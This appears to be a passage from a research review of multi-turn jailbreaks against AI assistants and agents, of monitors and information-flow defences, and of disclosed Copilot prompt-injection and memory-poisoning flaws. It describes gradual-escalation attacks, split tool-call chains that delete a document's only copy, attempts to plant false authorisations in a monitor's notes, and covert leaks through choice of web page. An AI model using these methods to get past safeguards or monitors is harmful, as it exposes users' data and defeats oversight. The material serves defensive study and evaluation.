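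Gradual escalation worked far better than plain retries in Li and colleagues' experiment. Researchers disagree about how to explain such results. The earlier turns may change the model's answer by making the final request look reasonable. Or a long conversation may succeed mainly because it gives the attacker more chances, in which case sending many single messages could work as well.

*M2S* (2025), a paper on turning multi-turn attacks into single messages, cites earlier findings that people who attacked models over several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time on a standard set of harmful requests. Automated single-message attacks on strongly defended models succeeded less than 10% of the time. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of turns, because a skilled person also reads each reply and changes tactics.

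In a further experiment on seven open models, Li and colleagues asked the same number of preparatory questions in each conversation before making one of 50 harmful requests. The questions became steadily more harmful, stayed mild throughout, or came in a random order. On Llama-3, the steadily more harmful questions succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 46% for mild questions and 48% for the random order, a difference that conversation length alone can't explain.

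The rising order only tied with mild questions on the two Vicuna models and with the random order on Mistral, although Li and colleagues describe it as the strongest on every model. The experiment controlled for the amount of text before the harmful request, but not for the number of times the attacker made that request. It is therefore good evidence against the idea that any long conversation weakens a model's safeguards, but weaker evidence against the idea that success depends on the number of attempts.

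In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested how the number of attempts affects success. They ran five published multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests, first with the attacks' original settings and up to 50 exchanges. They then allowed at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. They also checked how much each result depended on the judge by counting a success only if three different judges agreed. The table shows the results for GPT-5, the newest of the four models compared.

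| Attack | Up to 50 exchanges, attack's own judge | Up to 10 exchanges, attack's own judge | Up to 10 exchanges, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| Chain of Attack | 81% | 46% | 11% |
| ActorBreaker | 35% | 15% | 11% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71% | 65% | 8% |
| X-Teaming | 57% | 32% | 25% |

These figures give some support to both sides of the dispute. The success rates of Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming fell by 20 to 35 points when the attacks had fewer chances to retry or start again, so much of their reported success came from the number of attempts. The rate for Crescendo, which leads the conversation gradually towards the forbidden request and adapts to each reply, changed by five points or less on all four models.

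Crescendo's stability shows that it did not need 50 exchanges, but it still had ten chances to succeed, and Zhang and colleagues did not give a single-message attack the same number. They also found that running Crescendo's approach repeatedly, with some randomness in the wording, eventually did about as well as working through a prepared list of different strategies. An attacker who has a good way of steering a conversation can therefore gain from repeating the whole conversation.

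For one method, Foot-in-the-Door, judging affected the success rate even more than the number of attempts did. Its success rate on GPT-5 fell from 65% to 8% once all three judges had to agree. Li and colleagues used this method for gradual escalation and recorded a 71% success rate against GPT-4o, while Zhang and colleagues recorded 18% with ten exchanges and three judges. The two teams used different requests, so the figures need not match. Li and colleagues also used a five-point scale, and Zhang and colleagues found such scores more reliable than the yes-or-no judge supplied with Foot-in-the-Door. Even so, stricter judging might considerably narrow the gap between persistence and escalation, because a gradual conversation tends to produce related but incomplete answers, which a lenient judge may count as successes.

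### The value of learning from replies

An attacker who reads the model's replies can use each one to choose the next message. Li and colleagues measured how much this helps with three versions of X-Teaming, an attack in which several models cooperate. All three versions had at most seven turns and the same number of retries. The simplest followed one fixed plan. The intermediate version chose among several plans based on scores for earlier results. In the most advanced version, a language model read the whole conversation and chose the plan.

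| Target model | Fixed plan | Choice by score | Choice by a model that reads the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 27% | 34% | 47% |

The most advanced version did 20 to 28 points better than the fixed plan without using more attempts. Some of that gain may have come from having several plans to choose from, because Li and colleagues changed more than one feature at a time. But replacing scores with a model that reads the replies added 10 to 18 points, and both versions had several plans. The result fits CoSnitch, where the researchers used Copilot's explanations to decide what to ask next.

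The persistence experiment is limited in what it can prove because minor rewording after a refusal makes little use of the model's reply. A person who asks why the model refused, and then changes the request to meet the objection, is doing something closer to the most advanced version of X-Teaming. The small gain from ten retries shows that retrying with minor rewording is a poor strategy. That is somewhat reassuring for developers worried about impatient users, but not for those worried about attackers.

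These multi-turn successes mostly fit the definition of an inconsistent refusal better than that of a reversed one. The model refuses a direct request but accepts an equivalent one in another conversation after some preparation, and it may never have refused in that second conversation. An attack such as Crescendo can also include refusals, after which the attacker rewords the message or goes back a step, but the success rates combine conversations with and without refusals. Where the attacker assembles the forbidden answer from several harmless-looking replies, the failure is a split action.

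A clearer test would give every method the same number of chances to make the forbidden request. The researchers could send ten reworded requests in ten new conversations, send the same ten in one conversation after a refusal, and use ten messages in a gradual conversation. If the reworded requests worked equally often in new conversations and after a refusal, the earlier refusal would have made no difference. If the gradual conversation still did better when a strict judge scored the answers without being told which method produced them, the advantage could not come from extra attempts. To measure persuasion separately, the researchers would also need to add an argument after a refusal in some conversations and put the same argument at the start of others.

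### Evidence from Copilot itself

None of the controlled experiments above tested Copilot, so Larsen's 13% and CAISI's 80% cannot be turned into estimates for it. Most sent requests to a model without Microsoft's classifiers, search functions and output filters. These additions could lower the success rate by catching attacks that the model would have followed, or raise it, because an assistant that reads emails and web pages gives attackers more places to put instructions.

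The experiments also measure how a model or agent responds, not whether a separate safeguard runs at every step, so they have little relevance to the leak-check gap that Reprompt exploited. They are more relevant to the pretext that got Copilot to open the address, and to the disguised code that Copilot sometimes declined to run in the ChatMate research.

*The Scrutiny of Copilot's Guardrails*, a November 2025 post in a newsletter for people who work with Copilot, describes informal tests in which its writers sent prompts to Microsoft 365 Copilot in several organisations' accounts. They report that slight changes in phrasing could trigger or avoid a refusal, that the same prompt could produce different responses in different accounts or sessions, and that Copilot's behaviour varied between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

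The post's claims are plausible and agree with Larsen's findings, but they are weak evidence. The post does not give the number of prompts, attempts or refusals, or the criteria for counting a response as a refusal. Differences between accounts may come from administrators' settings, or from Microsoft releasing an update to some customers before others. In either case, the accounts would be using different systems, so the differences would not show that the same system refuses inconsistently.

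The writers' explanation of the cause also goes beyond what they observed. They propose that Copilot classifies the user's intent and assigns each prompt a risk score, and they say they developed this hypothesis partly with Copilot's help. Copilot may have invented the details, so its agreement adds little support. As the writers argue, the sensitivity to wording is evidence against a simple list of forbidden words. But it would look much the same if a separate classifier blocked the prompt, if the model refused it, or if the two disagreed from one run to the next.

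## Experiments on multi-step actions and on defences that cover them

In most of the experiments so far, researchers asked a model for one forbidden answer. They have also measured how often a forbidden action succeeds when it is split into steps, and have built safeguards that consider the earlier steps. Some of these safeguards estimate whether a sequence looks harmful, so they make some errors. Others enforce a fixed rule, such as where data may go, and protect only against attacks that the rule covers.

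### Chains of harmless-looking tool calls

In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) built 483 attacks from chains of tool calls. In one example, a user asks an agent to compress an important document into a ZIP archive, then to delete the original because the archive contains a copy, and finally to free space by deleting all ZIP archives. Each request sounds routine, but together they delete both the original and its only copy.

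An automated process produced the attacks. One model planned a chain of two to six tool calls in which every call before the last had to be harmless. A second model ran the chain in a test environment and repaired any call that failed. A third wrote user messages that would naturally lead to those calls. The researchers then gave the agent being tested a conversation in which it appeared to have completed the earlier steps. A fourth model sent up to three messages to try to make the agent take the last step, adapting each one to the agent's previous reply.

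Across eight agents, the last step succeeded an average of 80% of the time after one message and 91% after three. Seven of the agents exceeded 90%. Magistral-Small reached only 78%, mainly because it sometimes lacked the skill to finish the task. The agents refused less than 4% of the time, and GPT-4.1, which judged the results, rated fewer than 2% of the attacker's messages as harmful.

These rates are probably higher than most attackers could achieve. The researchers had written the earlier steps of the conversation themselves, so the agents never had to agree to them. Li and colleagues argue that an intruder who took over an account could forge a history in the same way, but someone without that access would have to persuade the agent at every step. The attacker also knew which tools and data the environment contained. In a smaller test on GPT-4.1 with real file and browser tools, the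 attacker received only the tools' descriptions, and the success rate on 32 tasks was 35.5%, compared with 12.5% without a chain planned in advance.

Splitting the task also accounted for only part of the success. On 390 of the cases, a single message asking for the final result succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 95% for the full chain, so most of these attacks would have worked without splitting. Some of the 22-point difference may come from retries, since the single message had one attempt and the chain normally had up to three. The last tool call did not have to be harmless either, so checking that call alone might have stopped some of the attacks.

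### Single-step and whole-conversation monitors on the same data

Li and colleagues did not test a separate monitor that follows the whole sequence. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compared such monitors with one that reads a single message at a time. They used DecomposedHarm, a dataset from Chen and colleagues' 2025 study of monitors for split requests. The dataset contains 582 harmful goals, each broken into 3 to 13 innocent-looking requests, and 583 harmless sequences. The language model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's replies, its tool calls and the tools' output. In a harder version, the researchers inserted unrelated harmless requests between the harmful ones.

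They also made 2,828 conversations in which a tool result contained a prompt injection. The agent carried out the injected instruction in about two-thirds of them. It ignored the instruction in the rest, and those conversations counted as harmless.

Each monitor scored messages from 1 to 10 and raised an alarm when a score reached a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that no more than 10% of harmless conversations triggered an alarm. The table gives the results with Gemma 4 as the monitor. An alarm counts as well timed if it comes after the agent first commits to a harmful act but before the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

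| What the monitor judges | Split tasks flagged | Split tasks with a well-timed first alarm | Followed injections flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message, read alone | 78% | 33% | 82% |
| The intent behind the whole conversation | 96% | 17% | No threshold met the 10% limit |
| The agent's current action, with the whole conversation as context | 94% | 43% | 99.7% |
| Relevant quotations selected from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% |

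Reading the whole conversation reduced the share of missed split tasks from 22% to 4%. The single-message monitor still caught 78%, even though each request was supposed to look innocent, because the agent's actions often looked worse than the requests. In one example, the agent drafts and sends an email to steal passwords long before it sends the stolen data to the attacker, and a monitor can recognise the email as harmful from that message alone. It would have much less evidence if every action were as harmless as opening an address that contains the word "copper".

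More context made the monitor that judged intent worse at handling injections, because it reacted to the attacker's text whether or not the agent had obeyed it. Even at its best threshold, it raised an alarm in 63% of the conversations in which the agent had ignored the injection. Such a monitor can't be used to decide when to stop the agent, though a security team might want an alert for every hostile email. Judging the agent's action instead solved the problem and lowered performance on split tasks by only about one percentage point.

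Almost all the badly timed alarms came too early. An early alarm still prevents the harm, but it interrupts the user before the agent has done anything wrong. In a further test, the agent refused at the first harmful step, but with most models, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations.

The 10% limit is generous, since someone who has 20 harmless conversations a day could have two of them interrupted. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same conversations they used for the results, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not show how a monitor would perform against someone deliberately trying to evade it.

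### Monitors that keep notes

Pramod and colleagues cite work by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, but one that tracked how suspicious signs accumulated detected it.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) developed a monitor of this kind, ShadowMem, in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*. It has two parts, both run by the same small language model. When the agent proposes a tool call, the first part updates a short set of security notes with what happened in the previous step. The second part reads the notes and the proposed call, then approves or rejects the call before it runs. If it rejects the call, the agent stops and a human operator receives an explanation.

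In one example, a user asks the agent to find a confidential strategy document, look up an outside contact and email the document to that person. ShadowMem first records that the document is confidential, then that the contact works for a potential competitor. It approves both searches but rejects the email.

The researchers tested ShadowMem on STAC attacks against an agent that used GPT-5.1. They compared it with a judge that read the full history without notes. The table gives the results for the versions that used Qwen3-4B. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes, and their number largely determines the cost of running it.

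| Monitor | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | None |
| Full history, untrained | 62.5% | 79.2% | 12,900 |
| Full history, trained | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
| Notes, untrained | 0% | 0% | 7,300 |
| Notes, trained (ShadowMem) | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

The untrained version with notes stopped every attack by rejecting everything, which shows why the share of harmless tasks completed matters as much as the attack success rate. Training made the notes useful by rewarding the model for correct decisions and for notes that helped it decide correctly at later steps. When the researchers pushed the model to write much shorter notes, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time, apparently because the notes lacked some of the warning signs.

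Wang and colleagues had only 41 attacks and 18 harmless tasks left for testing after training, so the difference between the two trained monitors is three or four attacks and three harmless tasks. The notes also reduced token use by nearly half, and that result is less sensitive to one or two unusual cases.

### Monitors that apply written rules

*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also keeps a record of earlier turns, but it uses explicit rules to decide what counts as a violation. It is designed for harmful conversations, not tool calls. It holds back each reply the assistant writes and searches the turn for 15 kinds of fact, such as a harmful aim in the user's message, a request to continue an earlier answer, and a procedure or a refusal in the assistant's reply. The search uses fixed text patterns, not a language model.

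SpecGuard then applies ten rules to these facts. Four forbid certain combinations within one turn, and six forbid combinations across two consecutive turns. One rule is broken if the user states a harmful aim in one turn, asks the assistant to continue in the next, and receives substantive, detailed help. A small state machine records whether the first half of each rule's combination has occurred. If the new reply would complete a forbidden combination, SpecGuard withholds it and identifies the rule and the passages responsible.

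The researchers compared SpecGuard with four other monitors on 10,075 conversations. Each cell in the table gives the share of harmful conversations flagged, followed by the share of harmless ones wrongly flagged.

| Monitor | SafeDialBench, Chinese | SafeDialBench, English | SafeMTData, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard | 98.4% / 2.8% | 96.9% / 10.7% | 90.7% / 3.6% |
| GuardReasoner | 62.7% / 3.0% | 47.5% / 1.8% | 58.3% / 6.5% |
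| WildGuard | 29.2% / 1.2% | 48.8% / 0.9% | 53.9% / 2.2% |
| BingoGuard | 22.4% / 1.2% | 15.9% / 1.8% | 5.6% / 7.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 8.7% / 0.7% | 9.5% / 0.2% | 13.5% / 1.7% |

SpecGuard flagged far more harmful conversations than the other monitors, but the comparison overstates its advantage because the others used their standard alarm thresholds, which kept false alarms very low. ShieldGemma flagged only 9.5% of the harmful English conversations in SafeDialBench, yet it scored a harmful conversation higher than a harmless one about 90% of the time, compared with 94% for SpecGuard. A more sensitive threshold would have narrowed the detection gap considerably.

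The four rivals also judged each turn separately. To test how much of the difference came from SpecGuard's memory, the researchers switched off the six rules that connect two turns. Those rules had caught only 25 of the roughly 1,950 harmful Chinese conversations that SpecGuard flagged. They caught more in English, with 172 in SafeDialBench and 184 in SafeMTData, and added few false alarms. Most of the detections therefore came from rules about a single turn, although these can also use facts about the earlier conversation.

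SafeDream, a monitor that accumulates evidence over several turns, is a closer competitor to SpecGuard. It flagged 91.8% of harmful conversations in SafeDialBench, with a false alarm rate of 6.6%. SpecGuard flagged 97.6% with a false alarm rate of 6.7%, averaged over the two languages. SafeDream's developers produced its figures in their own tests, so differences in procedure could account for some of the gap.

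SpecGuard's developers prove that its state machines apply the rules exactly. The proof does not cover mistakes made by the text patterns that first extract the facts. If a user expresses a harmful aim in words that the patterns miss, SpecGuard will apply its rules correctly to an incomplete record. The proof therefore does not guarantee SpecGuard's detection rates, which are measurements. Its speed is easier to rely on, at about 14 milliseconds per turn on an ordinary Apple processor.

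### Rules about where data may go

Information-flow control relies on labels attached to data, so it does not have to recognise an attack. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which labels every piece of data by how confidential it is and whether it comes from a trusted source. Before a tool call runs, FIDES checks the labels against a fixed policy.

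The labels also have to cover anything the model derives from the data. Once a model has read a secret, whatever it writes next might depend on it. A simple system therefore treats the rest of the conversation as secret too, which blocks even harmless web requests.

FIDES reduces this problem by hiding some tool results from the model. If adding a result would make the conversation more confidential or less trustworthy, FIDES stores the result in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. If the model needs to know something about the contents, FIDES restricts the form of the answer and continues to track the labels. Other results go straight into the conversation, where the model can use them to plan.

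Suppose that FIDES labels an email containing the marker phrase "copper lantern" as confidential, and that the policy forbids sending confidential data to outside addresses. FIDES would block both the first and the second address that contain the phrase, even if the request were reworded, because the label is attached to the data. It would also block "copper" and "lantern" in separate addresses, because each part inherits the label of the whole phrase.

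This protection holds by design, but only if someone labels the data correctly and every route out passes through the check. If the user types the phrase into the chat and the system treats everything the user types as public, the policy does not protect it. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Progent, a related system that enforces written permissions for tools, cannot control a tool that bypasses its checks.

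The policy can also block legitimate work, such as a web search for a manager whose name comes from work data. An exception for names would let an attacker send names out too. Hiding results also limits an agent, which cannot base its next action on a hidden result without further secure processing, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains. Developers therefore have to measure the share of tasks that an assistant can still complete under each policy.

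Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, separates the user's instructions from the data the agent reads. Only the instructions can determine what the agent does, so an injected email cannot add a step to the plan. Li and colleagues object that this does not address STAC, because the attacker in STAC writes the user's messages, which CaMeL would trust. They add that developers usually have to redesign an agent to use such a system.

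The same objection applies to part of Reprompt. CaMeL would presumably have treated the link's prompt as trusted unless the developer had marked text from links as outside content. But it would probably have treated the replies from the attacker's server as data, so they could not have added new instructions and the chain would have ended after the first exchange.

Neither system would necessarily stop the attack that deletes the ZIP archives, because no confidential data leaves and no outside text influences the agent. The developer would need a separate rule about deleting files.

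### Limits on addresses

A simpler rule restricts where an assistant can send data, without checking the data itself. If the assistant can open only sites on an approved list, it cannot send anything directly to an attacker's server, no matter how often someone asks or how they word the request. Splitting the data in two does not help the attacker, because both parts still have to reach a server that can receive them.

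This works only if the rule covers every web request, including those the browser makes, and no approved site forwards requests to other sites, as Bing did in SearchLeak.

An approved list also makes an assistant much less useful for searching the web. A developer could instead let the assistant open any address that the user typed or that appeared in search results, and block addresses that the model composes. The model could no longer write the marker phrase into a new address, but it could still reveal information through its choice of page. Choosing one of 32 existing pages can convey five bits, enough to identify a letter of the alphabet, so someone who could see the visits to all 32 pages could, in principle, learn a short secret one letter at a time. Limiting the pages per task would restrict how much could leak this way, but the choice of even a single page could reveal the answer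 to a yes-or-no question.

### Asking the user

Li and colleagues recommend asking for confirmation before destructive actions, although they did not test this against STAC. Confirmation makes most sense when the attacker and the user are different people. If an email contains injected instructions to send a file to a stranger, the user can refuse. But in STAC the attacker is typing the user's messages and would approve the action. Confirmation would help only if it came from someone else, such as the file's owner, or required something the attacker did not have.

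An honest user who is asked whether to delete all ZIP archives may not know that one of them contains the last copy of a document. Li and colleagues also suggest comparing the state of the system before and after an action. If the assistant predicted this change before acting, it could warn the user that no copy of the document would remain.

People may also stop reading confirmation messages if almost all of them concern harmless actions. A user who is asked to approve each of 20 tool calls has a strong reason to approve the 20th without looking. Asking only about rare, serious actions would reduce this risk, but the developer would have to know in advance which actions are serious, and the harmful step in a split action may look routine. Even software that blocks every unapproved action cannot guarantee that the user understood what they approved. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era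 of Agentic AI* lists wrongly approved permissions among the weaknesses of Progent, which otherwise enforces its rules strictly.

### The marker phrase under each defence

The table applies these defences to an assistant that must not send the phrase "copper lantern" to an outside address. The entries are predictions based on how each defence works, not test results, and they assume that the defence runs on every tool call.

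| Defence | Same address opened again | Request reworded | Phrase split over two addresses | What the design guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor that reads one action | Probably blocked | Probably blocked, since the phrase is still in the address | Probably missed | Only that the check runs |
| Monitor with notes, such as ShadowMem | Probably blocked | Probably blocked | Blocked if the notes record the first word and the monitor makes the connection | Only that the check runs |
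| Written rules, such as SpecGuard's | Blocked if a developer adds a suitable rule | Same | Blocked if a rule connects the two addresses | Exact use of the rules on the facts extracted |
| Information-flow control | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked if both parts keep the label | Correctly labelled data cannot leave by a controlled route |
| List of approved sites | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | No direct request to an unlisted site |
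| User confirmation | User asked again, unless the first approval still counts | User asked again | User asked twice, without seeing the whole phrase | No action without approval |

The results also depend on how much history a defence uses. In their review of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li and colleagues distinguish monitors that examine one turn, one conversation, or several conversations together. If an attacker sends "copper" in one conversation and "lantern" in another, a monitor that keeps no record between conversations cannot connect them. A list of approved sites would still work, because it doesn't depend on earlier messages. Information-flow control would work if the phrase kept its label in storage, including in any long-term memory the assistant carries into the second conversation.

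### Tests against attackers who adapt

A defence that stops a fixed set of attacks may still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. The STAC study illustrates this with defences that give the agent extra instructions. One instructed GPT-4.1 to weigh the possible harms and benefits before each tool call. Another instructed it to summarise what the user seemed to want from the whole conversation. A third, ToolShield, supplied safety guidelines derived from earlier attacks. The researchers also tested Spotlighting, Microsoft's technique for marking text. In a separate test, they gave the attacker the exact wording of four of the defences, including a general safety prompt that the table omits.

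| Instructions given to GPT-4.1 | Success after one message | Success after three messages | Success after three messages, attacker knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% | Not applicable |
| Spotlighting | 85.3% | 92.5% | 83.9% |
| Summary of the user's intent | 79.3% | 87.0% | 79.7% |
| Weighing harms and benefits | 58.6% | 86.7% | 79.5% |
| ToolShield | 68.5% | 78.1% | Not tested |

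The instruction to weigh harms and benefits looked by far the best after one message, but it had lost most of its advantage by the third. The agent's refusal rate fell from 30% to 6% over the same three messages. The attacker read each reply and tried again in the same conversation, so many of these cases look like reversed refusals, more so than the small gains from plain persistence in the previous section. But the researchers did not try the later messages in new conversations, where some might have worked immediately.

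Spotlighting is meant to separate outside text from the user's instructions, but here the user's instructions were the attack. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence of how well it protects against injected emails.

Attackers who knew about the defence succeeded 7 to 10 percentage points less often than those who didn't. According to the researchers, the informed attackers stopped relying on the natural flow of the conversation and tried to argue their way past the defence, for example by calling the request hypothetical. This gave the agent new reasons to refuse. An attacker with more information is not always a harder test. A developer who tested the harm-and-benefit instruction against only the informed attacker would have measured a success rate of 80%, although a less informed attacker succeeded 87% of the time. A fairer test would try several kinds of attacker and report the highest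 success rate.

Wang and colleagues tested ShadowMem in a similar way. The attacker knew how ShadowMem worked, including its instructions and criteria, and could see whether it blocked each action. Some attacks tried to plant a false authorisation in the notes, some tried to override the judge, and some tried both. The first two kinds succeeded 8.3% of the time, no more often than the original attacks, and the combined attack succeeded 12.5% of the time. The combined attack succeeded 37.5% of the time against the untrained version, which had previously blocked everything. The trained judge that read the full history let through 25%.

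These results are encouraging, but they come from the same small set of attacks. They also don't show what would happen if an attacker kept trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.3% chance of success, an attacker would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But repeating an attack would not help if ShadowMem always missed the same few attacks.

SpecGuard's detection rates come from completed conversations in existing datasets, where nobody could find out which words its patterns missed. An attacker who could see when SpecGuard withheld a reply might be able to reword the request until the patterns no longer matched. Rewording could be a bigger problem for SpecGuard than for ShadowMem, because fixed patterns do not interpret unanticipated wording.

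Rewording a request cannot change the label that information-flow control puts on a secret, or add a site to an approved list. An adaptive attacker therefore has to look for unlabelled data, a route that nobody controls, or an approved site that forwards requests. To find such gaps, developers would do better to list every route by which data can leave and try each one than to test thousands of prompts.

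Many combinations of attack and defence have no test results. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, examined 660 cases in which a source linked a particular attack to a defence. The sources had tested the defence against that attack in 278 cases (42%).

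## Evidence from assistants in use

Researchers and contest participants carried out the attacks described so far. Neither Microsoft nor the people who found Reprompt, SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak have reported a real victim of any of them. There is firmer evidence of a milder practice, in which ordinary companies sent out links designed to plant recommendations in assistants' memory. None of the published examples of these links used repetition to get past a safeguard.

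### What Microsoft and the finders said

When Microsoft fixed Reprompt in January 2026, iTnews wrote that there were no reports of anyone exploiting it. Varonis does not say in its account of the flaw whether anyone had. Microsoft described new protections in its statement to SecurityWeek but did not say whether any attacks had occurred.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the public record for SearchLeak, lists exploitation as "No". Microsoft gave the same answer for CoSnitch, and Varonis says it has seen no evidence of attacks using that flaw. For ReLeak, Infosecurity Magazine reports only that Cato was not aware of any affected customers.

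Microsoft can examine requests on its own servers, while a security company mostly sees its customers' systems. Microsoft's "No" is therefore stronger evidence, but it applies only as of a particular date. Microsoft published the SearchLeak record on 4 June 2026, eleven days before Varonis described the attack, and the record lists no later revision. It published the CoSnitch record on the same day as Varonis's post. Microsoft also rated the exploit code as "unproven" in both records, although Varonis had working demonstrations of both attacks.

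The CoSnitch record credits three people with finding the flaw: a Varonis researcher, a Microsoft employee and someone with no listed employer. Microsoft does not say whether they worked independently. If they did, the flaw was easy enough to find that an attacker might also have found it in the eight months between Varonis's report and the fix.

Automated trackers can make exploitation look more likely than it is. *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies CoSnitch as an "AI Incident", but its AI-generated explanation relies on the researchers' demonstration and identifies no victim. CVEFeed's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists one public exploit for SearchLeak, but the link leads to an archive of technology newsletters.

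### How much the lack of evidence shows

A lack of evidence is reassuring only if someone would probably have noticed an attack. Suppose there was a 20% chance that attackers had used a flaw, and that investigators would have detected such an attack nine times out of ten. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 2%. If they would have detected an attack only one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 18%.

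Varonis's description of CoSnitch suggests outsiders would have had trouble detecting it. Copilot's request to the attacker's server looked like any other request for a web page, and a change to Copilot's memory left no log entry that security tools would flag. Varonis's statement that it saw no attacks is therefore weak evidence that there were none. Microsoft could have searched its own records for prompts like the researchers', but its public records for SearchLeak and CoSnitch do not describe such a search.

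An organisation could look for the links that started Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch, because each link contained the opening prompt. The search tool that Microsoft (2026) recommends for a similar problem covers at most 30 days of raw data. A customer who started looking when Varonis published Reprompt on 14 January could have searched back only to mid-December, although Varonis had reported the flaw at the end of August. Organisations that keep copies of their logs elsewhere could search further back, but most people who use Copilot Personal at home have no such logs.

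ReLeak would have been harder to find this way because it began with an email and needed no click. The email might still have been in the mailbox, but an investigator would have had to recognise its text as an instruction to Copilot.

### Companies that planted recommendations

Microsoft's February 2026 report describes a practice the company calls AI recommendation poisoning. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts designed to plant promotional content in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor, in more than a dozen industries, such as health, finance and legal services.

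The companies usually hid the prompt behind a button that offered to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in. It contained a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a source to trust or cite in future. The most aggressive prompts added whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including a software package with ready-made code for such buttons.

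These links used the same entry point as Reprompt, but the companies wanted to influence later answers rather than steal data. The researchers found the links while investigating prompt injection and "reprompt-style behaviors", according to the description of the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast episode *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026).

Microsoft's report includes seven of the prompts, with the companies' names removed. None contains an instruction to do something twice or to try again after a refusal. Microsoft also lists the features that all the cases shared, which include an instruction to remember something but not one to repeat an action.

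The method could have missed some kinds of repetition, though. A link shows the prompt but not the assistant's response. If a company's first prompt failed and it sent out a reworded one, Microsoft would have counted two different prompts. With 50 prompts from 31 companies, some companies must have used more than one, but Microsoft doesn't say whether any of these were new attempts after a failure.

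The 50 prompts are also only attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people received or clicked the links, or how many assistants stored the instruction. It says the results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief signing a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation, are hypothetical.

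The count probably misses many prompts of this kind, because it covers only links in email, while most people would come across such buttons on websites. It also excludes instructions hidden in the text of web pages, so it doesn't measure how common indirect prompt injection is on the public web.

### Memory changes and the audit log

An organisation that suspects a planted memory has to find out what changed, when and why. However, according to Microsoft documentation from 13 April 2026, memory actions "don't generate audit log entries in Purview", Microsoft's compliance and auditing service. Johann Rehberger of Embrace The Red quotes this sentence in his account of attacks on Copilot's memory. It was still in the documentation in mid-May, but Microsoft may have changed this since.

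Rehberger objects that the memory feature was on by default, so content from outsiders could change how an assistant behaved without leaving an audit entry. In his demonstrations, the user saw a small "Memory updated" notice below their own message. He recommends that an assistant save a memory only if the user clearly asked for one, and otherwise just suggest it.

Administrators can find saved memories with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for legal and internal investigations, and can delete them. The search shows what Copilot currently remembers but provides no audit trail of how a memory got there. Rehberger also showed that an injection could delete memories, so an attacker could plant an instruction, use it and then remove it.

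In August 2026, Microsoft (2026) listed a feature in development that would keep earlier versions of memory items for investigations. Investigators could then recover a deleted instruction. To trace the instruction to a document or link, they would also need a record of what Copilot was reading when it saved the memory.

Microsoft logs other Copilot activity. By default, Purview records when administrators publish, remove or change Copilot agents, according to Microsoft's notice to customers. Microsoft's auditing guide explains how to search for users' interactions with Copilot, for example to check whether someone used a sensitive file in a prompt. An investigator could compare the time of a suspicious interaction with the content of a saved memory, but would have to infer the connection.

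### How serious the flaws were

Security teams often use scores on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10, to decide which flaws to deal with first. Microsoft scored SearchLeak at 6.5 (medium), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high). Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026) attributes the difference to disagreement over whether the victim has to do anything.

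The formula gives SearchLeak about 3.60 points for the damage it could do. It adds about 2.84 points for ease of attack if the victim has to act, or 3.89 if not, and rounds the total up to one decimal place. Microsoft and the database's analysts disagree only on whether the victim has to act. Microsoft's assessment that the victim does have to act fits the attack better, because the victim had to click a link. The database's analysts made their assessment on 8 June, a week before Varonis explained how the attack worked.

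The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* disputes the severity score of 7.5 and reports that the database's entry also shows 6.5. The change history reproduced by CVEFeed may explain why the entry has two scores, since the database first received Microsoft's assessment and added its own four days later.

Expert Insights also attributes the word "critical" to Varonis, in contrast to Microsoft's medium score. But Microsoft itself rated SearchLeak critical, as Taler notes. Microsoft uses a separate severity scale alongside CVSS, which is why it gave the flaw two ratings.

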